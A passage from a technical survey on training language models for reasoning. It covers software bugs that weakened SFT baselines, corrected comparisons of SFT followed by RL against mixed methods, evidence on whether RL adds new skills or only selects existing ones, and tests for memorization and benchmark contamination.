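
### Two bugs in the baselines

Mixing the stages can also look good because the sequential baseline was badly trained. Limozin and colleagues found that two errors in widely used software had caused this in much of the literature on mixed-policy methods.

The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A batch of examples is often too big for a GPU's memory, so the software divides it into micro-batches, computes a gradient for each and adds the gradients up before changing the weights. To save more memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, in the computer's main memory and run it on the CPU, but then it has to copy the gradients there. From September 2024, DeepSpeed made this copy only for the first micro-batch. The GPU added up the later gradients correctly, but the total never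 reached the optimizer. With a batch of 64 examples in eight micro-batches, for instance, each update would use only eight examples.

The bug made the recorded gradients much too small. AdamW rescales gradients, so the main harm probably came from wasted examples and noisier updates rather than smaller steps.

The other bug was in how OpenRLHF, a training framework, averaged the loss. SFT should average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, but OpenRLHF averaged within each mini-batch and then averaged the results. If one mini-batch has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1.0, the correct mean is 0.55. OpenRLHF's method gives 0.75, because each token in the shorter mini-batch gets ten times as much weight. The same error occurs when averaging across GPUs. It does little harm in pretraining, where software packs every mini-batch to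 the same length, but SFT examples vary in length, so nearly every update was slightly wrong.

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B in OpenRLHF with and without each fix and averaged its scores on six benchmarks. With both bugs, the model scored 48.3. Fixing the loss alone raised this to 49.1, fixing the optimizer alone to 53.4, and fixing both to 54.0. A separate implementation in verl, a framework that does not use DeepSpeed, scored 53.8, which is good evidence that the fixes restored normal training.

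The blended methods ran in verl, so the optimizer bug weakened only the SFT baselines they were compared against.

SRFT's baseline was weak for another reason. It was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than the other teams used, a larger batch and a different schedule. When Limozin and colleagues repeated SFT with those settings, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 48.3 instead of 53.8, so the poor settings lowered the score by about as much as the bugs did.

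### The corrected comparison

For the main comparison, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three passes of SFT over 46,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1's traces, then 500 steps of GRPO on the same problems, with no penalty for drifting from a reference model. They repeated the whole sequence three times, then did the same with Llama-3.1-8B. They also reran LUFFY and ReLIFT, once each because of the cost, and took the scores of the other mixed methods from their developers' papers.

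| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| LUFFY (rerun) | 46.3 | 58.0 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT (rerun) | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |
| Prefix-RFT (as published) | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| SRFT (as published) | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT (as published) | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |

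In mathematics, SFT followed by RL beat the best published blend of the two by 3.8 points on Qwen and 22.2 on Llama. On Qwen, SFT alone nearly matched the best blends. SRFT, a blended method, still led by 2.6 points in the other subjects, science and general knowledge.

LUFFY scored lower in the rerun than the 50.1 its developers had reported for Qwen, but even with their figure it would be almost seven points behind. The comparison on Llama is less exact because SRFT, Prefix-RFT and HPT used a simpler prompt there. LUFFY's developers had reported that Llama could not follow the full prompt. It could after correct SFT, so the earlier failure may have come from poor training.

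The reward curves suggest why the gap on Llama is so large. After SFT, Llama began RL with a reward of about 60%, whereas with LUFFY and ReLIFT it started near zero and never passed 30% in 500 steps. Llama was pretrained on much less mathematics than Qwen, so most of its own attempts failed and the mixed methods had few successes to reinforce, which is consistent with the argument for a cold start. LUFFY's weighting may have made this worse, since it gives little weight to tokens that are very improbable under the model, and most of a long DeepSeek-R1 trace was probably unfamiliar to Llama.

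The team also tried a much shorter RL stage, with 50 steps and a learning rate five times higher. Qwen still reached 55.6 in mathematics and 59.2 in the other subjects. By their estimate, SFT and this short RL stage together took 3.6 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. But the longer run that scored 57.0 would have needed about 14 × 10¹⁹ by the same count, roughly twice as much as LUFFY.

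The gains from RL after SFT bear most directly on the lock-in claim. After Qwen was fine-tuned on about 138,000 long traces, counting repeats, RL still added 4.8 points in mathematics. On Llama it added 9.8. During RL, Qwen's answers also shrank from about 5,000 tokens to 3,700 while its reward rose, so it lost some of the wordiness it had learned from its teacher without losing accuracy.

### What the correction leaves open

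Limozin and colleagues did not test RL alone. Their results show that SFT followed by RL beat methods that mix the two, but not whether it beat RL alone or whether RL would have improved the models more without SFT. They tested only two models, both trained on mathematics, so the benchmarks in other subjects measure how well that training carried over.

They also did not try blending after a sound SFT stage. As they point out, developers present the blended methods as replacements for the two-stage sequence, so none of those papers tests that combination. Chen, Han and colleagues tested a simple version of it. After SFT, they added an SFT update to every fifth or every tenth step of RL on Qwen2.5-3B. The average score fell slightly, from 32.2 to 31.5 and 31.4. This is evidence against simply repeating the demonstrations, but a method that selects them, as BRIDGE does, might still help a model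 that has had sound SFT.

The corrected results also don't refute BRIDGE, which Limozin and colleagues did not test. In the BRIDGE study, LUFFY roughly matched or beat SFT followed by RL on two of three models, whereas Limozin and colleagues found it more than ten points behind. The amount of SFT may explain part of the difference, since Limozin and colleagues had 46,000 problems and the BRIDGE study had 8,500. The learning rate may also have contributed. The BRIDGE study reports only one, 5 × 10⁻⁷. If it applied to both stages, SFT ran at a hundredth of the rate that Limozin and colleagues used, and may have taught the models much less than it could have.

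### Which studies the bugs affect

LUFFY's SFT baseline was trained with OpenRLHF, and Prefix-RFT reused LUFFY's baselines. ReLIFT's was trained with Llama-Factory, another framework that can use the faulty DeepSpeed code, but ReLIFT's developers have not released their configuration. HPT does not describe its SFT setup in detail. Limozin and colleagues could therefore only assume that the bugs were present in ReLIFT's and HPT's baselines.

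Chen, Han and colleagues trained in verl, so the DeepSpeed bug should not have affected them. The loss bug may have, because verl had it until November 2025 and they do not say which version they used.

The same question arises for every experiment in which SFT seemed to do lasting harm. A result needs checking if the team accumulated gradients with DeepSpeed's offloaded optimizer after September 2024, whether through the OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory or TRL framework. In the tests by Limozin and colleagues, the bugs always made SFT weaker, so they might explain some failures of SFT but are unlikely to explain results in which SFT followed by RL did better.

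### Copying less rigidly

Another group of methods keeps an imitation stage but changes what the model has to copy. The simplest is DFT, the probability-weighted loss mentioned earlier. If "Hmm" again has a probability of 0.01 and "12" has 0.98, ordinary SFT raises their raw scores in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 for "Hmm" and 0.02 for "12". DFT raises them in proportion to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 and 0.02, so the arithmetic gets about twice as large a push as the mannerism. The drawback is that DFT also gives little weight to necessary steps to which the model assigns a low probability.

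Miao and colleagues compared DFT with ordinary SFT on 10,000 mathematics solutions. Across six benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 13.5 after SFT and 24.2 after DFT, and the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 19.4 after SFT and 32.1 after DFT.

Their own method, RASFT, also takes account of whether the student needs the teacher. For problems of middling difficulty, the student writes three answers, and the correct ones join the teacher's solution as training targets. The teacher's weight falls as the student's success rises:

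teacher's weight = 1 + 2 × (1 − share of the student's answers that are correct)

Each correct answer by the student has a weight of 1, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. If the student fails every time, the teacher's solution is the only target. The teacher's share falls to 70% when the student has one correct answer, 45% with two and 25% with three. RASFT keeps DFT's weighting of tokens and adds a factor that reduces the update once the model has moved far towards a solution.

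RASFT averaged 27.7 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.5 points above DFT, but was only 0.3 points above DFT on the 7-billion-parameter model. Most of the improvement over ordinary SFT seems to come from DFT's weighting. Without that weighting, RASFT scored 14.4 on the smaller model, less than a point above SFT.

Miao and colleagues also report that RASFT beat GRPO by 23.5 to 20.3, but for this test they trained on only 2,000 problems and limited GRPO's answers during training to 1,024 tokens. They did not run RL after any of these methods, so the scores show which loss gives the better model after SFT, but not which leaves the model better able to learn from RL.

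The choice of traces may matter more than the choice of loss. Miao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 51.5 on MATH-500 after ordinary SFT and 70.7 after RASFT. Limozin and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long traces, using more than four times as many problems, and it scored 90.0. The two teams also sampled answers differently and set different length limits, but those differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

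Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, replace token-by-token copying with a reward for each step. They divide a teacher's solution into numbered steps and ask the model for the next step, given the ones before it. The model first thinks in its own words, then writes the step. A program compares this step with the teacher's and gives a reward of

2 × length of matching text / combined length of the two steps

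An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1. GRPO then compares several attempts at the same step. The reward doesn't depend on the model's thinking, so the model can reason in its own way as long as it arrives at a step similar to the teacher's. It can also learn from a problem it never solves, because some of its attempts will be closer to the teacher's step than others.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks.

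| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces | 16.6 |
| SFT on its final solutions | 16.3 |
| RL | 24.5 |
| SFT on final solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| Step-wise rewards | 27.6 |
| Step-wise rewards, then RL | 28.3 |

In this experiment, the model learned from the teacher's solutions through step-wise rewards, although SFT on the same solutions had seriously hurt performance. This result depended on filtering out steps on which all attempts earned nearly the same reward. When the team kept those steps, the average score was 24.7, the same as without training.

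None of these comparisons used an SFT baseline known to be free of the bugs. Miao and colleagues do not name their software. They used batches of 256 examples and processed two at a time on each of four GPUs, which implies 32 micro-batches per update. With that many, either bug could have done real harm if their software had it. But if they trained SFT, DFT and RASFT with the same code, a bug would have affected all three.

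The study by Deng and colleagues lacks that protection, because it appeared before the DeepSpeed bug was discovered. They used verl for RL and step-wise rewards but do not say what software they used for SFT. The team that created the dataset had released a model fine-tuned on the same problems, and it did even worse, averaging 11.7. The harm was therefore not limited to one team's run, though both teams could have used faulty software.

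## Whether reinforcement learning adds to the starting model or selects from it

How much a flawed imitation stage matters depends on what RL can do afterwards. If RL only makes a model more likely to give right answers it could already give occasionally, then it can't take the model beyond what it could do after SFT or supply what the demonstrations left out. If RL can teach the model new methods, it may overcome a poor start. Researchers first argued about this using existing models, then turned to artificial tasks in which they control what the model has learned.

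### The starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL only selects. They compared published RL-trained models with their starting models by pass@k. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, none of which had gone through SFT before RL. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but as k grew, the starting models overtook them on every benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9% at k = 128.

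Yue and colleagues also tracked both measures during their own RL training. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell. Elsewhere, they found that RL increased both the number of problems a model almost always solved and the number it never solved. On AIME 2024, the starting model could also solve nearly every problem that its RL-trained version solved at least once. Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Sampling more randomly from an RL model, to match the entropy of its starting model, recovered only part of the lost range of solvable problems.

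By contrast, distillation raised pass@k well above the starting model's at every k tested. The distilled model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can give a model new reasoning patterns from a teacher, whereas current RL methods cannot go beyond the starting model. *SFT or RL?* argues almost the reverse, that copying narrows a model and RL brings out its reasoning.

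### Lucky guesses and longer training

One objection is that a high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴) of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading the traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the starting model solved 25 such problems and produced at least one valid trace for 24 of them. On AIME 2024, it did so for five out of six, excluding one unclear case. The RL models' figures were similar, at 23 of 25 and four of six. These samples are small, but the curves cross in the same way in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

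Guessing therefore doesn't explain the result. But producing one valid trace in a thousand attempts is a weak ability. It is little use to someone who asks once, and a normal RL run would rarely sample that trace.

The other reply is that RL needs more training, and Yue and colleagues had left open whether that would change their result. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, May 2025) trained a model for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites it as evidence that long RL can let a model solve some problems that the starting model failed even with extensive sampling. ProRL started from a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so if its claim holds, a large amount of copying did not stop RL from extending what the model could do.

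### A map of reasoning paths

Pass@k shows whether a model finds an answer but not how many ways it has of getting there. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, tried to count them. They drew 256 answers to each problem and measured how similar every pair was, using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. They then grouped similar answers and counted the groups, separately for right and wrong answers. Each group stands for one path. The averages for their models with 1.5 billion parameters were as follows, with right paths given first and wrong paths second:

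| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| RL alone | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| SFT alone | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

RL removed many wrong paths and, in most cases, some right ones, which would explain why starting models do better at large k. SFT added right paths but kept many wrong ones. Matsutani and colleagues think SFT followed by RL works so well because SFT adds new right paths and RL then removes wrong ones. Even after RL removed some right paths, the model trained with both stages had more of them than the starting model.

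They also mapped individual steps by converting each sentence into a vector and grouping the vectors into 2,000 clusters. The clusters became the nodes of a graph, with an edge wherever a sentence in one cluster followed a sentence in another. RL concentrated the transitions on a few nodes, while SFT spread them over many.

A model that is right more often has more right answers to sort into groups and fewer wrong ones, so higher accuracy alone would produce part of the pattern in these counts, though it can't explain why RL reduced the number of right paths. ChrF also compares wording, so one method worded two ways can count as two paths. And the models came from different developers, who trained them on different data. Still, nothing in the counts suggests that copying DeepSeek-R1 left the students with a narrower range of solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the last row, which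 went through both stages, is ProRL's. RL halved its right paths on AIME 2025, so a model may become able to solve some new problems while losing variety on others.

### Combining two functions

With published models, nobody can be sure what the starting model had already learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing skills the model could not have seen before. They wrote 25 small functions that change a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. One, func_15, puts each character between « and ». Another, func_16, deletes a character if it repeats the one before it.

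To predict func_15(func_16("aab")), the model must first apply the inner function, which turns "aab" into "ab", and then the outer one, which gives «a»«b». If it reverses the order, func_15 gives «a»«a»«b», which has no adjacent repeated characters, so func_16 changes nothing and the answer is wrong. A model that knows both functions perfectly can therefore still fail by ignoring one or misreading the nesting.

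Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the separate functions. They showed it each definition, collected its correct traces, and fine-tuned it on those traces with the definitions removed, so it had to remember what each function name meant. They then trained it further in several ways, still without definitions, and tested it on combinations of functions it had not practiced in this second stage. They fine-tuned one version on its own correct answers to two-function problems, a method called rejection fine-tuning.

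| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two-function problems | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| RL on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on problems with four functions from about 1% to 15%, although the model had never practiced more than two. In the pass@k curves, the gap between the models before and after RL closed as k grew on problems with one or two functions, as Yue and colleagues had found, but widened on harder problems. With five functions, RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs put the model about 4 points ahead at one attempt and 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new ability because they trained and tested on problems the starting model could already solve, which gave RL little incentive to develop new abilities.

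The skill also carried over to Countdown, the number game used in the priming experiments. A model with basic Countdown skills solved 17% of problems with three numbers. After RL on combined string functions, and no RL on Countdown, it solved 35%. A model with the same string training but no basic Countdown skills failed completely. RL had taught the model something general about combining steps, but the model could only combine steps it already knew.

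### Separate skills or whole solutions

Yuan and colleagues compared RL with imitation, but their main experiments do not compare different kinds of SFT before RL. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does, so it tests lock-in more directly. They invented thousands of biographies and trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions such as what the business partner of a company's chief editor does for a living. The questions that matter require two skills, recalling facts learned in training and reading new facts in the prompt.

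One version of the model learned the two skills from separate examples. The other learned from worked solutions to combined questions. Before any RL, they scored as follows on combined questions:

| SFT on | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with a new relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Combined questions | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |

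Cheng and colleagues then divided the combined questions between SFT and RL in proportions from 10:90 to 90:10. The model that had learned separate skills gained much from RL at every split, while the model that had copied whole solutions gained almost nothing. After RL, the separate-skills model always scored higher on chains with a new relation. The copying model scored slightly higher only on familiar material, and only when more than 70% of the combined questions went to SFT.

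The set of separate examples was about half the size of the combined set, and the result held both below and above that size, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain it. But the RL questions came from the same pool as the copied solutions. RL may have produced no gain partly because its problems were too easy, especially in the runs with the most SFT. RL on unfamiliar chains would show whether the model had become harder to teach.

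Hu and colleagues use these two studies to reconcile the camps in their survey. They suggest that RL can extend what a model does, but only after SFT has provided the basic skills. (The survey and the biography study share a corresponding author, so this is not an entirely independent judgment.)

### What RL did not invent

An experiment in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) complicates that answer. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled names for the numbers. Evaluation problems give a starting number and a list of operations to apply, while inversion problems give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number. The demonstrations used forward reasoning, which suits evaluation problems, and backward reasoning, which suits inversion problems. To solve (x + 3) × 4 = 20 in ordinary arithmetic, forward reasoning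 builds the equation 4x + 12 = 20 and solves it, while backward reasoning divides 20 by 4 and subtracts 3.

The model was first fine-tuned to imitate solutions to problems with two to five steps, then trained with RL on problems with six to nine. The table gives its accuracy on the longer problems.

| Strategy in the demonstrations | Evaluation, before RL | Evaluation, after RL | Inversion, before RL | Inversion, after RL |
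|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 | 99.3 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Backward only | 11.9 | 11.6 | 38.9 | 96.0 |
| Both, chosen at random | 64.3 | 97.1 | 27.1 | 94.1 |

The model that had copied both strategies quickly learned to match each problem to the right one. The other two never discovered the strategy they had not seen. Despite this apparent lock-in, the model that had copied only backward reasoning could still learn, and it improved by 57 points on inversion. The demonstrations had limited which methods RL could work with. RL also needed harder problems than those used in SFT. When RL used problems of the same length as the demonstrations, both single-strategy models became slightly less accurate on longer problems.

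Krishnamurthy and colleagues then chained problems together so that each answer fed into the next, and ran RL on chains of three to five parts. RL helped a model whose demonstrations had included some two-part chains, but it did not help a model that had learned only the separate parts. They describe the latter result as "in tension" with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

The difference may come from how often the model succeeded before RL. Yuan and colleagues trained on pairs of functions, which their model could already solve in some attempts. The biography model that had learned separate skills answered about a third of familiar combined questions before RL. A model given chains of three to five parts without ever having seen two-part chains may almost never succeed, which would leave GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Running RL on two-part chains first would test this. If it worked,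 RL would not need demonstrations of combining, as long as it started with combinations short enough for the model to get some right by chance.

### How RL builds a shortcut

Abdulsalam and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that RL can add to the starting model. They trained a small model from scratch on made-up rules for rewriting strings, then used RL to teach it to reduce long strings to a single symbol. They limited answers to 256 tokens, which was too short to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The starting model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could reliably solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts.

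It did so by merging rules. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model learned to go from "bae" to "a" in one move. The merged moves were valid, and the model reused them on new problems. They became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single-rule steps at about 12,500, so anyone running a shorter experiment would have concluded that RL merely strengthened what the model already did. This gives some support to the argument for longer training.

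Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first, then stalled. It also produced many more invalid moves, because imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including bad steps that happened to do no harm. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and an invalid move appears in one of the successes and three of the failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it makes the move more likely. With half the group correct, GRPO gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the move gets a total of 1 − 3 = −2 and becomes less likely. SFT on a teacher's traces has the same weakness when developers filter them only by the final answer.

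Arguably, the starting model already knew every step and lacked only the room to write them out, since the token limit made these problems unsolvable. But RL built a new procedure out of known rules, and how well it did so depended on whether pretraining had shown the model those rules in useful sequences. The result also held for an ordinary language model. On problems about simplifying logic circuits, RL enabled Qwen3-4B to find short, valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before RL.

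### From artificial tasks to mathematics

In an artificial task, researchers can list the basic skills and check that the model has them. They can't do this in mathematics, where the model has already seen many combinations of skills during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study.

Some results from string functions carry over to other tasks. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on separate mathematical skills usually brought accuracy on each above 69%, but that models still mostly failed on problems that needed two skills together, as they did after RL on single string functions. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary problems in pairs, so that the model needed the first answer to solve the second. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after RL on pairs, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter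 model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. Scores on standard tests rose as well, so the models had learned more than how to read chained questions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

Other results suggest limits to what RL adds. In Park, Kaur and Arora's *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), RL without SFT taught models to solve larger Countdown problems and problems whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure, but some structures remained difficult. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes research that divides mathematical problem-solving into planning, execution and checking. RL mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew how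 to plan. On less familiar problems, they hit a "coverage wall" because they planned poorly. Joining two problems end to end does not test this kind of planning, because the question already specifies what to do first.

These experiments suggest that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their length or number. RL added nothing after training on the biography solutions, which a program had built in a fixed pattern, moving from fact to fact. The arithmetic demonstrations that set a ceiling also showed only one strategy. DeepSeek-R1's traces are complete solutions too, but copying them gave students more ways to reach an answer, and RL still added 5 to 10 points afterward in the corrected comparison with mixed methods. Complete solutions therefore do not necessarily restrict a model. The risk is greatest when they all follow the same route and the model can solve the RL problems by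 repeating it.

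## Testing for memorised reasoning by changing the problem

Researchers can test whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it by changing the problem so that a recalled solution fails but reasoning still succeeds. The card game that Jin and colleagues used to study forgetting, in which the player makes 24 from four cards, can be changed in this way. If the cards are J, K, 2 and 2 and face cards are worth 10, one solution is 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. If a jack is instead worth 11 and a king 13, adding the four cards gives 28, and the player has to find another solution, such as 11 + 13 + 2 − 2. A model that searches for combinations can adapt to the new values, but a model that has learned to add these four cards will get it wrong.

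### Two tasks with new rules

The game comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). The team gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using equal compute. As in Jin and colleagues' study, the test changed the values of the face cards from 10 to 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one face card.

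In the second task, the model follows written directions through a city and chooses an action at each step. It trained with compass directions such as "northwest" and then had to answer with "left", "slightly right" and so on. Each task has a version in text and a version with images, and the prompt states the current rule. Under the new rules, the models solved the following percentages of hands and chose the right action in the following percentages of steps:

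| Task | After initial SFT | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

RL raised every score and SFT lowered every score. Under the old rules, the two methods were comparable except in the card game with images, where SFT did much worse. None of ten further SFT runs with other settings scored above 30%. Memorization can't fully explain the low score in that row, because the model had not mastered the old rule either.

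RL's gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed about 85% of the hands. The gains also depended on retries, in which a checker flagged a wrong answer and the model tried again. RL raised the score under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one round.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images while keeping the rules the same. The model from which both the SFT and RL versions were trained solved 23.6% of hands with red cards. After training on black cards, the SFT model solved 13.7% and the RL model 41.2%. For navigation, they trained on New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities. The success rate rose from 16.7% (3 routes) to 77.8% (14 routes) with RL and fell to 11.1% (2 routes) with SFT, a decline of one route.

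RL still needed some SFT first. When the team applied RL directly to the text version of the card game, every run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured replies (in one case a Python program to search for the solution), so the checker could not extract an answer. This agrees with the argument for a cold start.

Too much SFT was also a problem. One navigation checkpoint had trained for so long that it chose the right action less than 1% of the time under the new rule, and RL from that checkpoint did not restore its performance. However, RL used only the old rule, so the model got no reward for reading the list of allowed actions. The experiment shows that practice under the old rule does not restore the ability to follow a new one. Testing whether the model could still learn the new rule would require RL on that rule.

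### What the new rules changed

The new rule in the card game also makes the arithmetic harder, because it requires numbers above 10 that did not appear in training. The printed prompts are also inconsistent. They give face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but the answer template below still gives them the value 10. If the prompts in the experiment had the same error, a model could fail by following the template.

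The rule change in the navigation task may be too easy. The printed directions contain both kinds of instruction, as in "turn right to face northwest", so the model can often follow the new rule by copying "right" instead of "northwest". The RL model's score of 91.8% is therefore weak evidence of spatial reasoning, though the SFT model's 1.3% is strong evidence that it had stopped using the list of allowed actions.

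The study also provides little evidence about distillation, because its SFT examples contained no worked reasoning. In the card game, each example gave the card values and a finished equation. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which SFT without reasoning traces led to poor generalization. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on records that included mistakes and the checker's replies, and performance under the new rule still fell. They took this as evidence that SFT itself causes memorization, but these records did not contain full reasoning traces either.

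### Whether unvaried prompts explain the failure

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the failure on changed rules to the training prompts. If every training prompt says that face cards count as 10, the model can learn to predict every answer without using that sentence, so it fails when the rule changes.

They tested this by stating a new rule in the prompt but scoring answers by the old one. A model that follows the prompt should fail this test, and a model that ignores it should do as well as before. They also trained models with several values for the face cards and with reasoning traces. The table shows the percentage of hands that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved:

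| Training | Old rule | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Old rule, with a number from 14 to 19 | New rule stated, old rule scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 68 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT on traces | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 0 |
| SFT on traces, varied prompts | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Brief SFT on traces, then RL | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 0 |

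The model trained to copy answers with unvaried prompts was ignoring the rule in the prompt. It scored 68% when the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring used the old one, close to its usual 71%. When trained with varied prompts, it solved 64% of hands in which face cards were worth 5, a value it had not seen in training.

However, varied prompts hardly helped when face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13, perhaps because models that had copied only answers were weak at arithmetic with larger numbers. In the column for larger numbers, a single number between 14 and 19 reduced their success to 2% or 4%, even though the meaning of the face cards hadn't changed. A model could therefore read the rule correctly and still fail the original test. SFT on traces largely solved both problems, with or without varied prompts.

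The prompts mattered more in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the commands up, down, left and right, then tested it with arbitrary symbols instead. After SFT on answers, the model succeeded 98% of the time with the original commands and never with the new ones. After SFT on traces, it succeeded only 22% of the time with the new commands. When each training example used four random words as commands, SFT on answers reached 84% and SFT on traces reached 100%. Because the words changed every time, the model couldn't rely on remembering them and had to read what they meant.

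Unvaried prompts don't explain every failure. After SFT on answers, Qwen solved 61% of hands in the card game under the old rule and 23% when face cards were worth 5. It scored only 1% when the prompt stated a new rule but the scoring used the old one, so it wasn't simply applying the old rule.

The comparison with RL is also less favorable to SFT than it looks. The traces came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same two tasks, so the students were copying methods that the teacher had practiced through RL. Llama's RL run in Sokoban went badly, reaching 43% under the old rule, while SFT on answers reached 92%. The team chose each model's checkpoint by its average score on the tests, including those with changed rules, which hides any decline later in training like the one Chu and colleagues observed. In hands of five cards, where the search is longer, Llama scored 37% after RL and at most 23% after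 any kind of SFT.

The effect of SFT on generalization can change direction as training continues. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, report that SFT on long traces first lowers performance in other subjects, then restores and improves it. Testing during the dip would make SFT look worse than it is. The outcome also depends on the quality of the traces and the ability of the starting model, and better reasoning came with weaker safety behavior. In the card game studied by Jin and colleagues, by contrast, performance under the new rule peaked early and then declined. Researchers therefore need to test several checkpoints to see which pattern occurs.

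### Problems the model has seen before

A model can also recall solutions from pretraining. Much of the pretraining text comes from the web, which includes well-known test problems and their solutions, a problem called contamination. It also affects models trained with RL alone, because they start from the same pretrained model.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for memorisation by giving models only the first part of a problem. One problem in MATH-500 begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Those words don't determine the rest of the question, but Qwen2.5-7B completed it exactly, with the condition that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then answered it correctly. Llama-3.1-8B produced a different question about divisors.

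The table shows how often a model reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after reading the first 60%. All figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
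| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

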